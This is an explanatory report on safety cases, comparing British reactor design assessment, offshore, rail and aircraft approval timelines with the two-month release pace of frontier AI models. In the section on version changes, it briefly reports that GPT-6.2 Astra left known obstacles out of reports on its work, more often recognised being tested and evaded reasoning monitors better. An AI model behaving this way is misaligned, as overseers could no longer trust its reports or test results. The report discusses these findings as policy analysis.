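# Safety cases and the pace of frontier AI releases: how long they take to build and review

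## What a safety case is and how often frontier models are released

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces its first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Before that, safety assurance mostly meant checking a design against a rulebook. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that rulebooks gave companies little reason to assess the safety of the whole system. A safety case requires the company to do that assessment, and the reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument persuades them otherwise.

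In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed using safety cases for frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability when released. This is difficult because a safety case takes months or years to prepare and assess in industries that already use them (several years for a new reactor design in Britain), while the leading AI developers each release a new top model roughly every two months.

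### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case for a footbridge might claim that it will safely carry up to 200 people at once. The argument is that 200 adults weigh about 16 tonnes, that the bridge can bear 24 tonnes, that rust is the only thing likely to weaken it much over ten years, and that inspectors will find the rust before it makes the bridge unsafe. The evidence is a load test at 24 tonnes, certificates for the steel and an inspection schedule.

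The load test doesn't show that the bridge is safe until someone explains why 24 tonnes is enough. If the town later lets delivery vans onto the bridge, the safety case no longer holds, even though the test result is still true.

Buhl and colleagues therefore treat the setting, or scope, as a fourth part of a safety case, alongside objectives (the top claim), arguments and evidence. In their sketch for an AI model, the objective is a less than one in ten million chance per year that the model causes an event that kills 1,000 or more people. The sketch relies on an inability argument, meaning that the model is safe because it lacks the capability to cause this harm. The evidence includes test results, a report from outside specialists who tried to make the model misbehave, and a forecast of how much users might improve the model's performance after release. The sketch is illustrative, and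 Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a case built this way would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

### System cards

AI developers already publish a long document, called a system card, with each major model. It reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a typical example, covers jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), hallucinations, health questions, alignment, how well a monitor can follow the model's reasoning, and then dangerous capabilities. Some sections cover tests by outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body.

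A safety case would need much of this as evidence. It would also need an argument connecting that evidence, which explains why these tests cover the ways the model could do serious harm, why these scores are good enough, and what change would overturn the conclusion. Buhl and colleagues insist that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practice is a safety case.

System cards now resemble safety cases more than they used to. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers threat modelling and safeguards as well as test scores, and it includes formal determinations. The central one, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), is that both models in the release meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry. But this determination only rates the models on OpenAI's own scale. Under the proposal by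 Buhl and colleagues, the developer would also have to justify the scale and explain why a model at that level, with those safeguards, is safe enough to release.

A developer that has put its model at the Critical level for cybersecurity cannot easily make the simplest safety argument, that the model is too weak to do harm there. It has to argue that its safeguards work or that the model will not use its capabilities to do harm. Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to assure the safety of such systems reliably.

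A safety case also has to be ready before the decision it informs, whereas OpenAI published the GPT-6.2 card on 17 November 2026, the day it released the models. Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of these documents, published his four days later.

Frontier safety cases are at an early stage. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to them in their safety policies, and that AISI made them a research programme in 2024. AISI's researchers have since published sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model lacks dangerous cyber capabilities. Feakins and colleagues think this work uses the name of the method but omits much of the practice. In older industries, work on a safety case starts at the design stage and continues until the system is retired, whereas AI safety cases mostly justify a finished model at the point of deployment. They point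 out that an aircraft engine is fit to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the bird-strike test is one step among many. A developer that tests a finished model and finds nothing alarming has much less evidence of safety than that process provides.

Feakins and colleagues discuss an objection to safety cases from Greenblatt, an AI alignment researcher, who argues that developers would do better to concentrate on collecting evidence. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical proof that safety cases work in any industry, though most practitioners believe they do.

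The complaint about late starts matters most for pace. A developer that begins the safety case when it begins designing the model can finish much of the writing by the time training ends, while one that waits for the finished model has to do all of the work after the model is ready to sell and before it is released.

### Four periods

"How long does a safety case take?" can mean four things, and much of the disagreement about whether AI developers have time to make safety cases comes from confusing these meanings.

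Preparation is the time the developer spends building the argument and gathering the evidence. Review is the time an assessor independent of the people who wrote the case spends judging whether it is adequate. Repair is the time spent fixing the problems found in review, which may require more training, a new safeguard or a narrower release, and then reviewing the changes. Validity is how long the finished case stays true.

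The first three can delay a release. Preparation can overlap with training, and an assessor who sees drafts can start early, but testing the final model has to wait until it is finished. Repair is the hardest to plan for because its length depends on what problems are found. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it withheld access through its programming interface pending more safety work, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*. Other companies use that interface to build the model into their products. That autumn, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety problems. Playtech's *OpenAI lansează GPT-6.2 Astra și Sol* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra launched less than two months after that decision. If GPT-6.2 is in effect the repaired model, the repair was fast by the standards of any other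 safety-critical industry, but it took about as long as OpenAI's usual gap between top models.

The longer a safety case stays valid, the less work the developer has to do. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues includes safety margins for a year of expected improvement in the prompts and software that people build around a model. It also includes a margin for further training, with a threshold set at 10% of the computing power used in pre-training (the long first phase, in which the model learns from a very large body of data). Once the margins run out, the developer must prepare a new case.

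A year is also about the minimum time a safety case would need to remain valid. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with a retirement date no earlier than 9 November 2027. Anthropic has released its latest top models ten to twelve weeks apart. If each successor also stays in use for about a year, the company will have four or five generations in use at once, and each will need a valid safety case.

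### Release dates

The table lists the most capable general release in each of OpenAI's 2026 steps and the three most recent steps in Anthropic's top line. The date given for Fable 5 is the date of its system card.

| Developer | Release | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 23 April | 49 |
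| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol (public release) | 9 July | 77 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | – |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | 69 |

OpenAI's releases were 57 days apart on average over the period. The two longest gaps are among the last three, so the gaps did not shrink steadily. The release that OpenAI cancelled would have fallen in the most recent gap.

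Anthropic's earlier flagships kept a similar pace. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* (2025) is dated 24 November 2025. Its *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), published on 30 June 2026, compares the new mid-range model with Opus 4.8. Three more Opus versions therefore came out within 218 days, an average of at most 73 days per version.

Counting only the top model gives the slowest estimate of the release pace. OpenAI's *Release*, the company's dated index of announcements, also lists GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol on 29 September and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. With those included, the average gap between releases from 3 September to 17 November falls below 19 days. The cheaper models belong in the count because OpenAI describes GPT-6.1 Sol as having "near-Astra intelligence", and a model near the top of the range is a frontier model by the usual definition.

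Anthropic also released Sonnet 5 in June, Opus 5 in July, and Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 in September. Haiku 5.5 followed in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic unveils new Fable, Mythos models as competition heats up*. Including the three Fable releases, Anthropic had at least eight launches in the 153 days from 9 June to 9 November, or about one every three weeks.

An assessor who serves the whole industry has to handle all of these companies' releases. By TecAdmin's count, Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. With Anthropic's release on 9 November and OpenAI's two models on 17 November, three American companies released six new models in ten days, counting Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as one. Launches tend to cluster. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) noted in April that GPT-5.5 came a week after Anthropic's newest model. An assessor with enough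 staff for the yearly average would therefore be short-staffed in a month like November.

Giving a model a single release date is also a simplification, because access can widen in stages. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and announced the worldwide rollout of GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October, 34 days later. Since a safety case covers a system in a particular setting, widening the group of users can require new arguments even if the model has not changed.

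### New training runs and upgrades

A developer can reuse more of its last safety case when less of the model is new, but companies only partly disclose how much is new.

GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. The Next Web calls it OpenAI's first fully retrained base model (the model that comes out of pre-training) since GPT-4.5, which implies that GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 were built on older base models. GPT-6 Astra also looks like a new run. In its system card, OpenAI describes changes ranging from the mix of pre-training data to how answers are graded during reinforcement learning, the later phase that rewards a model for good output. Changing the pre-training data mix requires redoing at least some of the pre-training. GPT-6 Sol and Luna are closely related to Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* describes training them "with similar methods", so an assessor could reuse reasoning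 about the methods but would need new test results for each model.

Anthropic's pairs work differently. The company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) explains that the two are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is open to everyone, and Mythos only to participants in Anthropic's trusted access programmes. Their safety cases can share evidence about capabilities but need separate arguments about safeguards and users. Much the same is true of version 5.2, which NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as an upgrade. According to Goel's *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities*, Anthropic reported that the 5.2 model matched or beat recent versions on most alignment measures, and that Fable's cybersecurity and biology safeguards were as robust as before. If an assessor confirmed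 those findings, much of a safety case for Fable 5.1 could still apply to Fable 5.2.

Old evidence may not apply to a new model, though, even when the version number changes only slightly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* calls GPT-6.2 Astra a "new frontier model", but its number suggests a modest revision of GPT-6 Astra. The two scored about the same on most alignment tests. However, the system card summary that Mowshowitz goes through also lists weaker resistance to jailbreaks, which led OpenAI to adjust what the models refuse, and a greater tendency to leave known obstacles out of reports on finished work. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released externally at its "High" level for AI self-improvement, so any claim that the released model fell below that level would no longer hold.

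Two further changes are more serious because they affect the evidence itself. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested, and in some experiments it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A developer that wanted to carry over the old results would first have to show that the same tests still measure the same thing. Engineers in other industries call this kind of work change impact analysis. It identifies which claims and evidence a change to the system invalidates, and for GPT-6.2 Astra there would be many.

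### When the work takes longer than the interval

What happens, then, when preparation and review together take longer than the release interval?

Suppose a developer finishes a new model every I days, and it takes T days from then to build the model's safety case, have an assessor review it, make any repairs and get it accepted. Each case can close before the next model is ready as long as T is shorter than I. If T is longer, cases overlap, and on average T/I of them are open at once. With OpenAI's average interval of 57 days, a process that took a year would mean between six and seven open cases.

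More assessors would let those cases proceed in parallel, but would not by themselves shorten each one. Each verdict would still take a year, and by then the company would have finished six more models. The developer can accept the wait and hold back a model that its competitors may already have matched. It can release the model first, but then the assessor is judging a system that the public has been using for months. Or it can shorten T by starting the case earlier, reusing more of the last one, or asking the assessor to review less.

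## Reactor design assessment in Britain

Britain's nuclear regulators are trying to shorten their reviews by starting earlier and reusing more existing work. In June 2026 they set out how they would assess a new reactor design within two years, compared with an official estimate of about four. They have run this process, called Generic Design Assessment (GDA), since 2007. Their published reports show in some detail how an outside body spends its time when reviewing a large safety case.

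In a Generic Design Assessment (GDA), the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the environmental regulators examine a reactor design, usually before anyone applies to build it at a particular site. ONR's guidance for vendors, *New Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), explains that they do this early because a designer can change a reactor fairly easily while it is still a proposal, but a change after construction starts may mean replacing expensive equipment. Vendors don't have to take part, but those that do hope to reassure investors and future operators.

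A vendor that succeeds receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation from ONR, valid for ten years, and a matching statement from the environmental regulators. An operator still needs a site licence, environmental permits and ONR's consent to begin nuclear construction, and it has to expand the vendor's general safety case into one for its own site. ONR does not reassess the parts it has already accepted unless something changes, so one assessment can serve several power stations. This makes a review lasting years easier to justify for a reactor than for an AI model that its developer may replace within months.

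### The three steps

ONR's guidance allows 12 months for the first step, 12 for the second and 24 for the third.

Step 1, initiation, is mostly planning. The vendor and the regulators agree on the scope of the assessment, the documents the vendor will submit and the timetable. The vendor describes the design and its main hazards, lists the engineering codes it has followed, and hands over any findings by regulators in other countries. It also sets out assumptions about earthquakes, weather and nearby population that should hold at many British sites, and explains how it will show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the legal test in Britain. It lists where its documents fall short of British expectations and agrees a plan to fix the gaps.

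In Step 2, called fundamental assessment, the regulators start judging the design. They examine the main safety claims and the methods behind them, looking for anything that would rule the reactor out. The vendor submits the top-level chapters of its safety case, followed by more detailed reports on an agreed schedule. It also gives the environmental regulators plant descriptions, drawings and estimates of the radioactive waste the reactor will produce. The vendor also needs an expert opinion on whether Britain could dispose of that waste.

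In Step 3, detailed assessment, the regulators examine the evidence. The vendor supplies full analyses of faults, hazards and security risks, and ONR may run its own calculations to check some of the results. The Environment Agency, England's environmental regulator, consults the public on its preliminary findings before it decides.

For a full design, ONR typically covers 22 technical topics, including chemistry, structural integrity and human factors. It reviews the highest-level claims broadly and then samples only some of the detail, mainly where a weakness would be most serious.

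The regulator still samples a large number of submissions. Rolls-Royce SMR, a British company, is taking a small modular reactor, many of whose parts will be built in factories, through GDA. During the 16 months of Step 2, the Office for Nuclear Regulation sampled more than 900 submissions and held more than 250 interactions with the company, or about 56 submissions and 16 interactions a month, according to its *Generic Design Assessment of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2024). The schedule for Step 3 included more than 1,000 further documents.

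### Questions and revisions

The regulators raise questions at three levels. They use a regulatory query to ask for clarification, a regulatory observation when they see a possible shortfall that the vendor must do new work to resolve, and a regulatory issue when the shortfall is serious enough to prevent acceptance. If the vendor answers a query badly, the regulators can raise it to an observation.

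An observation starts a long exchange between the vendor and the regulators. The vendor writes a plan describing the work and how long it will take, and the regulators review it. The vendor then does the work, which may involve new analysis or a change to the reactor, and updates the affected parts of the safety case. The regulators assess the revised documents and may ask further questions.

In one observation on the Rolls-Royce design, the Office for Nuclear Regulation wanted the company to define what its safety case would cover for the spent fuel pool and the route fuel takes through the plant. It also wanted the company to show that the safety case material would arrive in time for a meaningful assessment. The references include the fifth issue of a company report and the third issue of a schedule of possible faults.

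The number of documents can also grow. When Step 2 began, the regulators had agreed a schedule of more than 500 documents with the company, according to World Nuclear News' *UK assessment of Rolls-Royce SMR design progresses*. ONR later gave a figure of more than 900 submissions, but that may count revised versions separately, so the two totals may not be directly comparable. Step 2 involved hundreds of documents even though it finished on schedule and ONR raised only two observations and no regulatory issues.

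A delay in one topic can hold up the others, because many topics depend on each other and ONR starts the next step only when every relevant one is ready. If the wait is long, ONR may move its specialists to other work, which can delay the assessment further. Each step also has a cut-off date for new information, including answers to questions.

### Freezing the design

The regulators also need the design to remain stable while they assess it. ONR requires the vendor to list all the documents that define the plant and to freeze that list at a date called the design reference point. The safety case must match the listed design exactly. After that date, the vendor has to classify each proposed change by its possible effect on safety and alert ONR to the more significant ones. ONR can decline to include a late change in the assessment.

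Rolls-Royce SMR declared its first design reference point in December 2023, about eight months into Step 2 and 20 months after the GDA began. ONR's judgement at the end of the step applies to that version. The company expected to declare further reference points during Step 3, with at least two more versions of the safety case to match. It fixed one version of the design at a time and recorded what changed between versions, so assessors can work out which of their earlier conclusions still hold. External evaluators of AI models have a similar problem when the checkpoints they test (versions of a model saved during training) keep changing.

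If a vendor changes a design after ONR has accepted it, ONR may need to reassess the affected parts, including any effects elsewhere in the plant. This change impact analysis depends on tracing each claim to its evidence, and ONR requires vendors to make those links clear.

### How long the assessments have taken

ONR gives dates only by calendar year for the first four designs to finish assessment, so the table shows the shortest and longest possible times for each. The Rolls-Royce SMR is still under assessment.

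| Design | Start | Finish | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR (EDF and Areva) | 2007 | 2012 | 4 to 6 years |
| AP1000 (Westinghouse) | 2007 | 2017 | 9 to 11 years, including a pause of several years |
| UK ABWR (Hitachi-GE) | 2013 | 2017 | 3 to 5 years |
| UK HPR1000 (CGN, EDF and GNI) | 2017 | 2022 | 4 to 6 years |
| Rolls-Royce SMR | April 2022 | Not before February 2027 | At least 58 months |

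The table leaves out two other designs from the first round, which their vendors withdrew partway through.

The Environment Agency's guidance *New nuclear power plants*, last updated in 2023, puts a full GDA at around 48 months and reports that experience so far supports this. On the dates in the table, only the UK ABWR could have finished in less than that. The estimate assumes no pause, good documents that arrive on time, quick answers to questions and no lengthy redesign, so it is closer to a best case than an average. The comparison with the table is also rough because the four finished designs went through an older four-step process, which the regulators replaced in 2019.

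The Rolls-Royce SMR was the first design to enter the new three-step process, and its finish date has moved more than once. In 2023 the Office for Nuclear Regulation expected the whole assessment to take 53 months and end in August 2026. By July 2024 it was expected to take 57 months and end in December 2026, because Step 3 had grown from 25 months to 29. The Environment Agency's *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026), published in July, says the public consultation will start in February 2027. The agency has to consider the responses before it decides, so the assessment can no longer end in December 2026.

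The assessment of the SMR-300, a small reactor from the American company Holtec, also ran past the official estimate for a single step. Step 2 began in August 2024, according to the Environment Agency's *Holtec's SMR-300 completes Generic Design Assessment*. The agency published its findings in *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec International SMR-300* (2026) on 31 March 2026, about 20 months later, compared with the 12 months in the guidance. Holtec had chosen a two-step assessment, so the regulators have finished the fundamental assessment but have not done the detailed assessment that a Design Acceptance Confirmation requires.

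### The vendor's time and the regulator's time

These durations include more than review, because the vendor is still writing, and often still designing, while the regulators work.

The Rolls-Royce records show some of the preparation that came before the GDA. Design work began in 2015, about seven years earlier. The company's consortium also held 18 publicly funded meetings with the regulators before it entered the process, according to *Review of nuclear new build approval processes* (2022) by the Nuclear Innovation and Research Advisory Board (NIRAB), which advised the British government. The company applied in December 2021, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Rolls-Royce SMR*, and the regulators began work the following April.

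From then on, preparation and review overlap. Rolls-Royce SMR submitted the first version of its main safety case chapters at the start of Step 2 and the second version at the end. The regulators assessed material from one version while the company prepared the next, so the published dates are not enough to separate writing time from reviewing time within those 16 months. The calendar years given for the four finished designs are even less informative.

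The Environment Agency expects the availability of information from the vendor to determine how long a GDA takes. NIRAB likewise said that design maturity is a key factor in how fast a project gets through approval, and that vendors are often overconfident about their readiness. These views are a reason to doubt that hiring more assessors would shorten the process much, though both bodies also recognise that regulators can be short of staff.

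The vendor pays for the regulators' work. ONR recovers all its costs from the start of Step 1, including those of the contractors and research it commissions. ONR says it commits a team of specialists for several years, and it expects the vendor's own costs to be significantly higher than ONR's charges. Rolls-Royce SMR reported £210 million of government funding and £280 million of private capital, intended to speed up its design and get it through at least Step 2. Most reactor companies would need to do much of that engineering anyway, so the £490 million total does not measure the cost of a safety case.

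### The two-year target

The regulators say their 2026 plan responds to a strategic steer from the Prime Minister, lessons from recent assessments, and the government's acceptance of the Nuclear Regulatory Review's principles. The government wants these principles to speed up the construction of nuclear power stations. The Office for Nuclear Regulation says that none of the changes will lower standards for safety, security or environmental protection.

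Half of the reduction from 48 months to 24 comes from no longer counting initiation. The old estimate included 12 months for this step, but the new target excludes it because it involves no design assessment and its length depends partly on how well the vendor has prepared. Without initiation, the target reduces the time from 36 months to 24, a cut of a third. Vendors still have to prepare, but they can now do so alongside early discussions with the regulators, which may also shorten the total time.

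A one-third reduction would still be large compared with recent practice. Steps 2 and 3 of the Rolls-Royce assessment will take at least 46 months. Holtec's Step 2 alone took most of two years.

The regulators are also tightening the entry criteria for Steps 2 and 3. Before the assessment begins, they will check that the vendor has a stable design and a full set of documents. Much of this moves work earlier, because the vendor has to write the same documents before the two years start. It should also save some work. If the first complete version is close to final, assessors spend less time on material that the vendor later replaces, and a change in one system is less likely to undo finished reviews of others. The saving will vary with the design, and the assessment will still take longer if the vendor changes its design partway through or submits poor documents.

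Stricter entry also has a drawback. In 2019 ONR accepted that vendors were unlikely to arrive with complete documents, since they benefit most from a GDA while the design can still change. A vendor that finishes its design before anyone assesses it may find a serious problem only when it is more expensive to fix. The regulators offer advice before Step 2 and between Steps 2 and 3 to reduce this risk. Time spent on that advice may not count towards the two years, but it still adds to the wait for a vendor that is ready to build.

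Reusing other regulators' judgements could save more work. In its summary of the new policies, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says it will draw on assessments by trusted regulators abroad to reduce duplication. ONR has long allowed vendors to submit documents they wrote for other countries. However, its 2019 guidance lists reasons why a foreign assessment may not apply in Britain, including its age, its level of detail and its assumptions. ONR still has to reach its own decision, so the saving depends on how much checking it considers necessary.

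A planned single framework should also remove some repetition, though vendors would still have to prove the same things. The regulators intend to replace their separate guidance documents by spring 2027, and they want to issue one joint decision on whether a design is acceptable. They also aim to make evidence from one stage easier to reuse at the next.

Some companies may skip GDA and apply directly for a site licence. To grant one, ONR needs about as much confidence in the design as it would have after Step 2 of GDA. This route can bring the licence forward, but the company must still provide information equivalent to Step 3, the detailed assessment, before ONR lets it begin nuclear construction.

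The first designs to enter the process since the announcement are at an early stage. TerraPower's Natrium, a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, officially started in June (World Nuclear News, *TerraPower's Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process*, 2026). In September the government directed the regulators to begin assessing the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor (World Nuclear News, *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment*, 2026). Its American developer, X-energy (2026), expects the assessment to take about three years, even with help from documents that the American regulator has already reviewed. The new plan would also take three years if initiation took one year and the assessment two.

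Two years would be a fast assessment for a reactor, but it equals nearly 13 of OpenAI's average release intervals in 2026.

### Whether faster assessment weakens scrutiny

A regulator under pressure to finish in two years might examine a design less closely. ONR's assurance that its standards will stay the same only partly addresses this concern, because ONR works by sampling and could apply the same standards to fewer documents. It might also accept an overseas regulator's conclusion that its own specialists would once have challenged, and any mistake in that conclusion could carry over into ONR's assessment.

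The regulators can reasonably reply that if much of a four-year assessment is spent waiting for documents and rereading revised ones, they can remove that time without reducing scrutiny. The Rolls-Royce record is consistent with this, since the company expected to revise its safety case several times during the process. But the published figures do not show how much of the 46 months was spent waiting, so it is unclear whether removing the wait would be enough to reach 24 months.

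Public scrutiny could also shrink. The regulators are reviewing how they consult the public and looking for efficiencies. In the Rolls-Royce assessment, the consultation is one of the last steps before the decision, so cutting it short would be an easy way to save time. Fewer weeks for comment would also give outsiders less opportunity to find problems.

Even a successful two-year assessment might not bring a new reactor into service much sooner. NIRAB cited work suggesting that the shortest route to deploying a small or advanced reactor in Britain would take about 13 years. It concluded that improving the approval processes alone would not shorten this significantly, because financing, government policy and the maturity of the design also control the pace. That finding dates from 2022, before the current plan, but it suggests that the government can remove only a limited amount of delay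 by asking ONR to work faster.

For the Rolls-Royce design, ONR reported the number of submissions it sampled, the number of interactions it held and the shortfalls it found. If it does the same for Natrium and the Xe-100, readers can check whether the shorter assessments examine less evidence, after allowing for differences between the designs and any work foreign regulators have already done.

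## Offshore installations, railways and aircraft

An oil company must send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting production from a new platform in British waters, and at least three months before making a major change to one already in use. Both periods are much shorter than a reactor assessment, partly because they start only when the company submits a finished case, whereas reactor vendors write much of theirs during the assessment. Railway authorities also have a few months to decide. Aircraft certification takes years, and the regulator has no fixed deadline.

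### Offshore safety cases after Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that every offshore installation have a safety case accepted by the regulator. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, became responsible for assessing these cases. According to HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), the new rules took effect on 31 May 1993, and after 30 November 1995 nobody could lawfully operate an installation without an accepted case.

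HSE therefore had 30 months to assess more than 200 cases for installations that were already running. It first chose 64 as examples and assessed them early, according to *New Safety Rules Challenge U.K. Operators, Regulators*, which Hudson wrote in 1994 while working at HSE. Every company had at least one case in this group. HSE asked companies to apply the lessons to their remaining cases before it examined those in detail. It expected this to help most with mobile rigs, which are often very similar.

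HSE also found that its own assessors were wasting time by examining some cases in more depth than necessary and duplicating each other's work on similar issues. They also sent companies so many formal notes that the notes caused confusion. HSE began raising problems by telephone, letter or meeting, and sent a formal note only if discussion failed to resolve them.

HSE met the deadline. Baily (1996) reports in *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* that it accepted 225 cases and refused none. Many companies got their cases accepted only by committing to major improvements. Baily, who also worked at HSE, says operators had too little time to finish all the necessary improvements before the deadline. In effect, HSE let them make some of the improvements after acceptance, while the platforms stayed in use.

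HSE gave each company a chance to resolve a problem before it would reject a case, so the lack of refusals does not prove that the review was lax. HSE's parent body estimated that the regime had cut the average risk to an individual worker by about 70%, though the estimate relied on a sample of figures from the operating companies. Hudson, however, describes an accepted case that relied on a platform's ability to vent an explosion, based on the original drawings. The company had since modified the platform and installed new equipment, so the case described a situation that no longer existed.

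### How HSE assesses a case today

The current rules are *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*. They set different notice periods for different activities, and the regulator can shorten any of them.

| What the company wants to do | Minimum notice | Does it need the regulator's acceptance? |
|---|---|---|
| Start operating a new production installation | Six months | Yes |
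| Bring in a drilling rig or other non-production installation | Three months | Yes |
| Convert a non-production installation to production | Three months | Yes |
| Make a material change to an accepted case | Three months | Yes |
| Make a material change for a combined operation with another installation | Six weeks | Yes |
| Drill a well | 21 days | No, but the regulator can object |
| Alter a production installation's well without drilling | 10 days | No, but the regulator can object |

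In the first five rows, the company must wait for acceptance, even if the notice period has run out. In the last two, it can start unless the regulator objects, but an independent well examiner must look at the plans first.

HSE's *Framework Diagram* (2021) allows 180 days to assess the safety case for a production installation, counted from the day the company submits it. An assessment manager carries out an initial review by day 15 and returns the case if it has little prospect of acceptance. The manager also writes instructions telling each specialist which parts to examine. The specialists confirm the instructions by day 30 and raise their main concerns by day 85, and the company has until day 104 to respond. Between days 85 and 120, the manager checks progress and considers whether to ask for an extension. The specialists finish by day 170, and a separate decision maker accepts or rejects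 the case by day 180.

For a non-production installation or a material change, HSE follows the same steps, but its decision is due by day 90. The specialists have until day 40 to raise concerns. The initial review takes as long as it does for a new platform, so all the time saved comes from shortening the technical assessment and the exchanges with the company.

A company planning a new production installation also has to send the regulator a design notification well before it submits the safety case. It has to do this early enough for both the design and the safety case to take account of any comments the regulator makes within three months. The regulator has to reply even if it has no comments. The time taken by the notification process does not count towards the 180 days.

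### How long offshore reviews take in practice

The 180 and 90 days are planned durations, and HSE can extend them if the company agrees. Baily's figures can be used to roughly estimate the actual durations in the regime's early years. Between the November 1995 deadline and the end of May 1996, HSE accepted another 42 submissions, about seven a month. At the end of May it had 31 more under assessment. If submissions were arriving at a steady rate and the backlog was stable, the average submission spent about four and a half months with HSE (31 divided by seven). This falls between the three and six months in today's rules, which is plausible because the submissions included new installations, major modifications and platforms that companies were abandoning.

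The 2015 regulations gave HSE a second large batch of cases. Companies had three years, from July 2015 to July 2018, to update their existing safety cases to comply, and they did so for 320 installations, or about nine a month. *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019) surveyed companies, workers' safety representatives and regulators about the change. Most respondents thought safety cases were still the most effective way to control major hazards offshore. But the documents had grown, to 1,000 pages according to one workshop participant. Some companies complained that different inspectors wanted different content and levels of detail, and a safety representative described the safety case as almost impenetrable for workers.

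The regulator's assessment charges came to about 6% of what companies across the industry spent on complying. The cost analysis published with the same *Post Implementation Review* estimates that the regulator charged about £8,100 per installation, though the most expensive assessments ran to tens of thousands of pounds. The best estimate of the companies' own costs is £140,000 for a production installation and £120,000 for a non-production one. Those costs include work beyond the document itself, such as briefing staff and extending the independent checks on safety equipment, so the figures don't compare writing alone with reviewing. They still suggest that halving the regulator's work would have saved the industry little money. It might have saved time, since a company can add people to its own work but not to the regulator's.

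Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, has 90 days to respond to a new safety case, according to its *What is a safety case*. That is half the time HSE has for a production installation. NOPSEMA can also respond by telling the operator that it is unable to decide yet and proposing a timetable. A developer or government that copied the 90-day limit for AI models would need to know how often NOPSEMA uses this option, because the limit alone gives little indication of when a decision will come.

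### Railways

A train operator in the European Union needs a safety certificate, which covers how the company manages safety, and a new type of train needs an authorisation before it can carry passengers. The Railway Safety Directive of 2016 gives the authority up to four months to decide on a certificate, and the Interoperability Directive of the same year sets the same limit for vehicle authorisations.

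In both cases the authority first checks that the application is complete, and has a month to tell the applicant what is missing. The four months start when the authority has all the information it needs, so an incomplete application delays their start. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, also has four months to decide on a safety certificate, under 2006 regulations that replaced an earlier system of railway safety cases.

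These limits cover only the last part of the assessment. Before a manufacturer applies to have a new train authorised, independent bodies check the design against technical standards, and another independent assessor reviews how the manufacturer has managed the risks. Their certificates and reports go into the application. The authority can decide in four months largely because others have already done much of the detailed checking. The legal limit is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to establish that a new train or signalling system is safe.

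An AI regulator could divide the work in the same way. External evaluators would test the model and report before the developer applied, and the regulator would check their reports and the argument connecting them. This would shorten the regulator's review, but the time before release would fall only if the evaluators could start before training finished.

### Aircraft

An aircraft manufacturer needs a type certificate, which confirms that a design meets airworthiness requirements. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues these certificates in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issues them in the EU.

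In aircraft type certification, the authority writes detailed requirements in advance, such as how much load a wing must bear and how quickly passengers must be able to get out. The manufacturer then shows by test, analysis or inspection that the design meets each one. This is not a safety case in the strict sense, because the manufacturer doesn't have to make an overall argument that meeting the requirements makes the aircraft safe enough. The authority made that judgement when it wrote them. Part of the process does resemble a safety case. For systems such as flight controls, the manufacturer has to work out how they could fail and show that the more dangerous a failure would be, the less likely it is.

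Prescribed requirements make each approval more predictable, but they depend on decades of experience with similar aircraft. When a design has features the rules did not anticipate, the FAA writes special conditions for it. A regulator of frontier models would have to write such conditions often, because it has much less experience to draw on and the models' capabilities keep changing.

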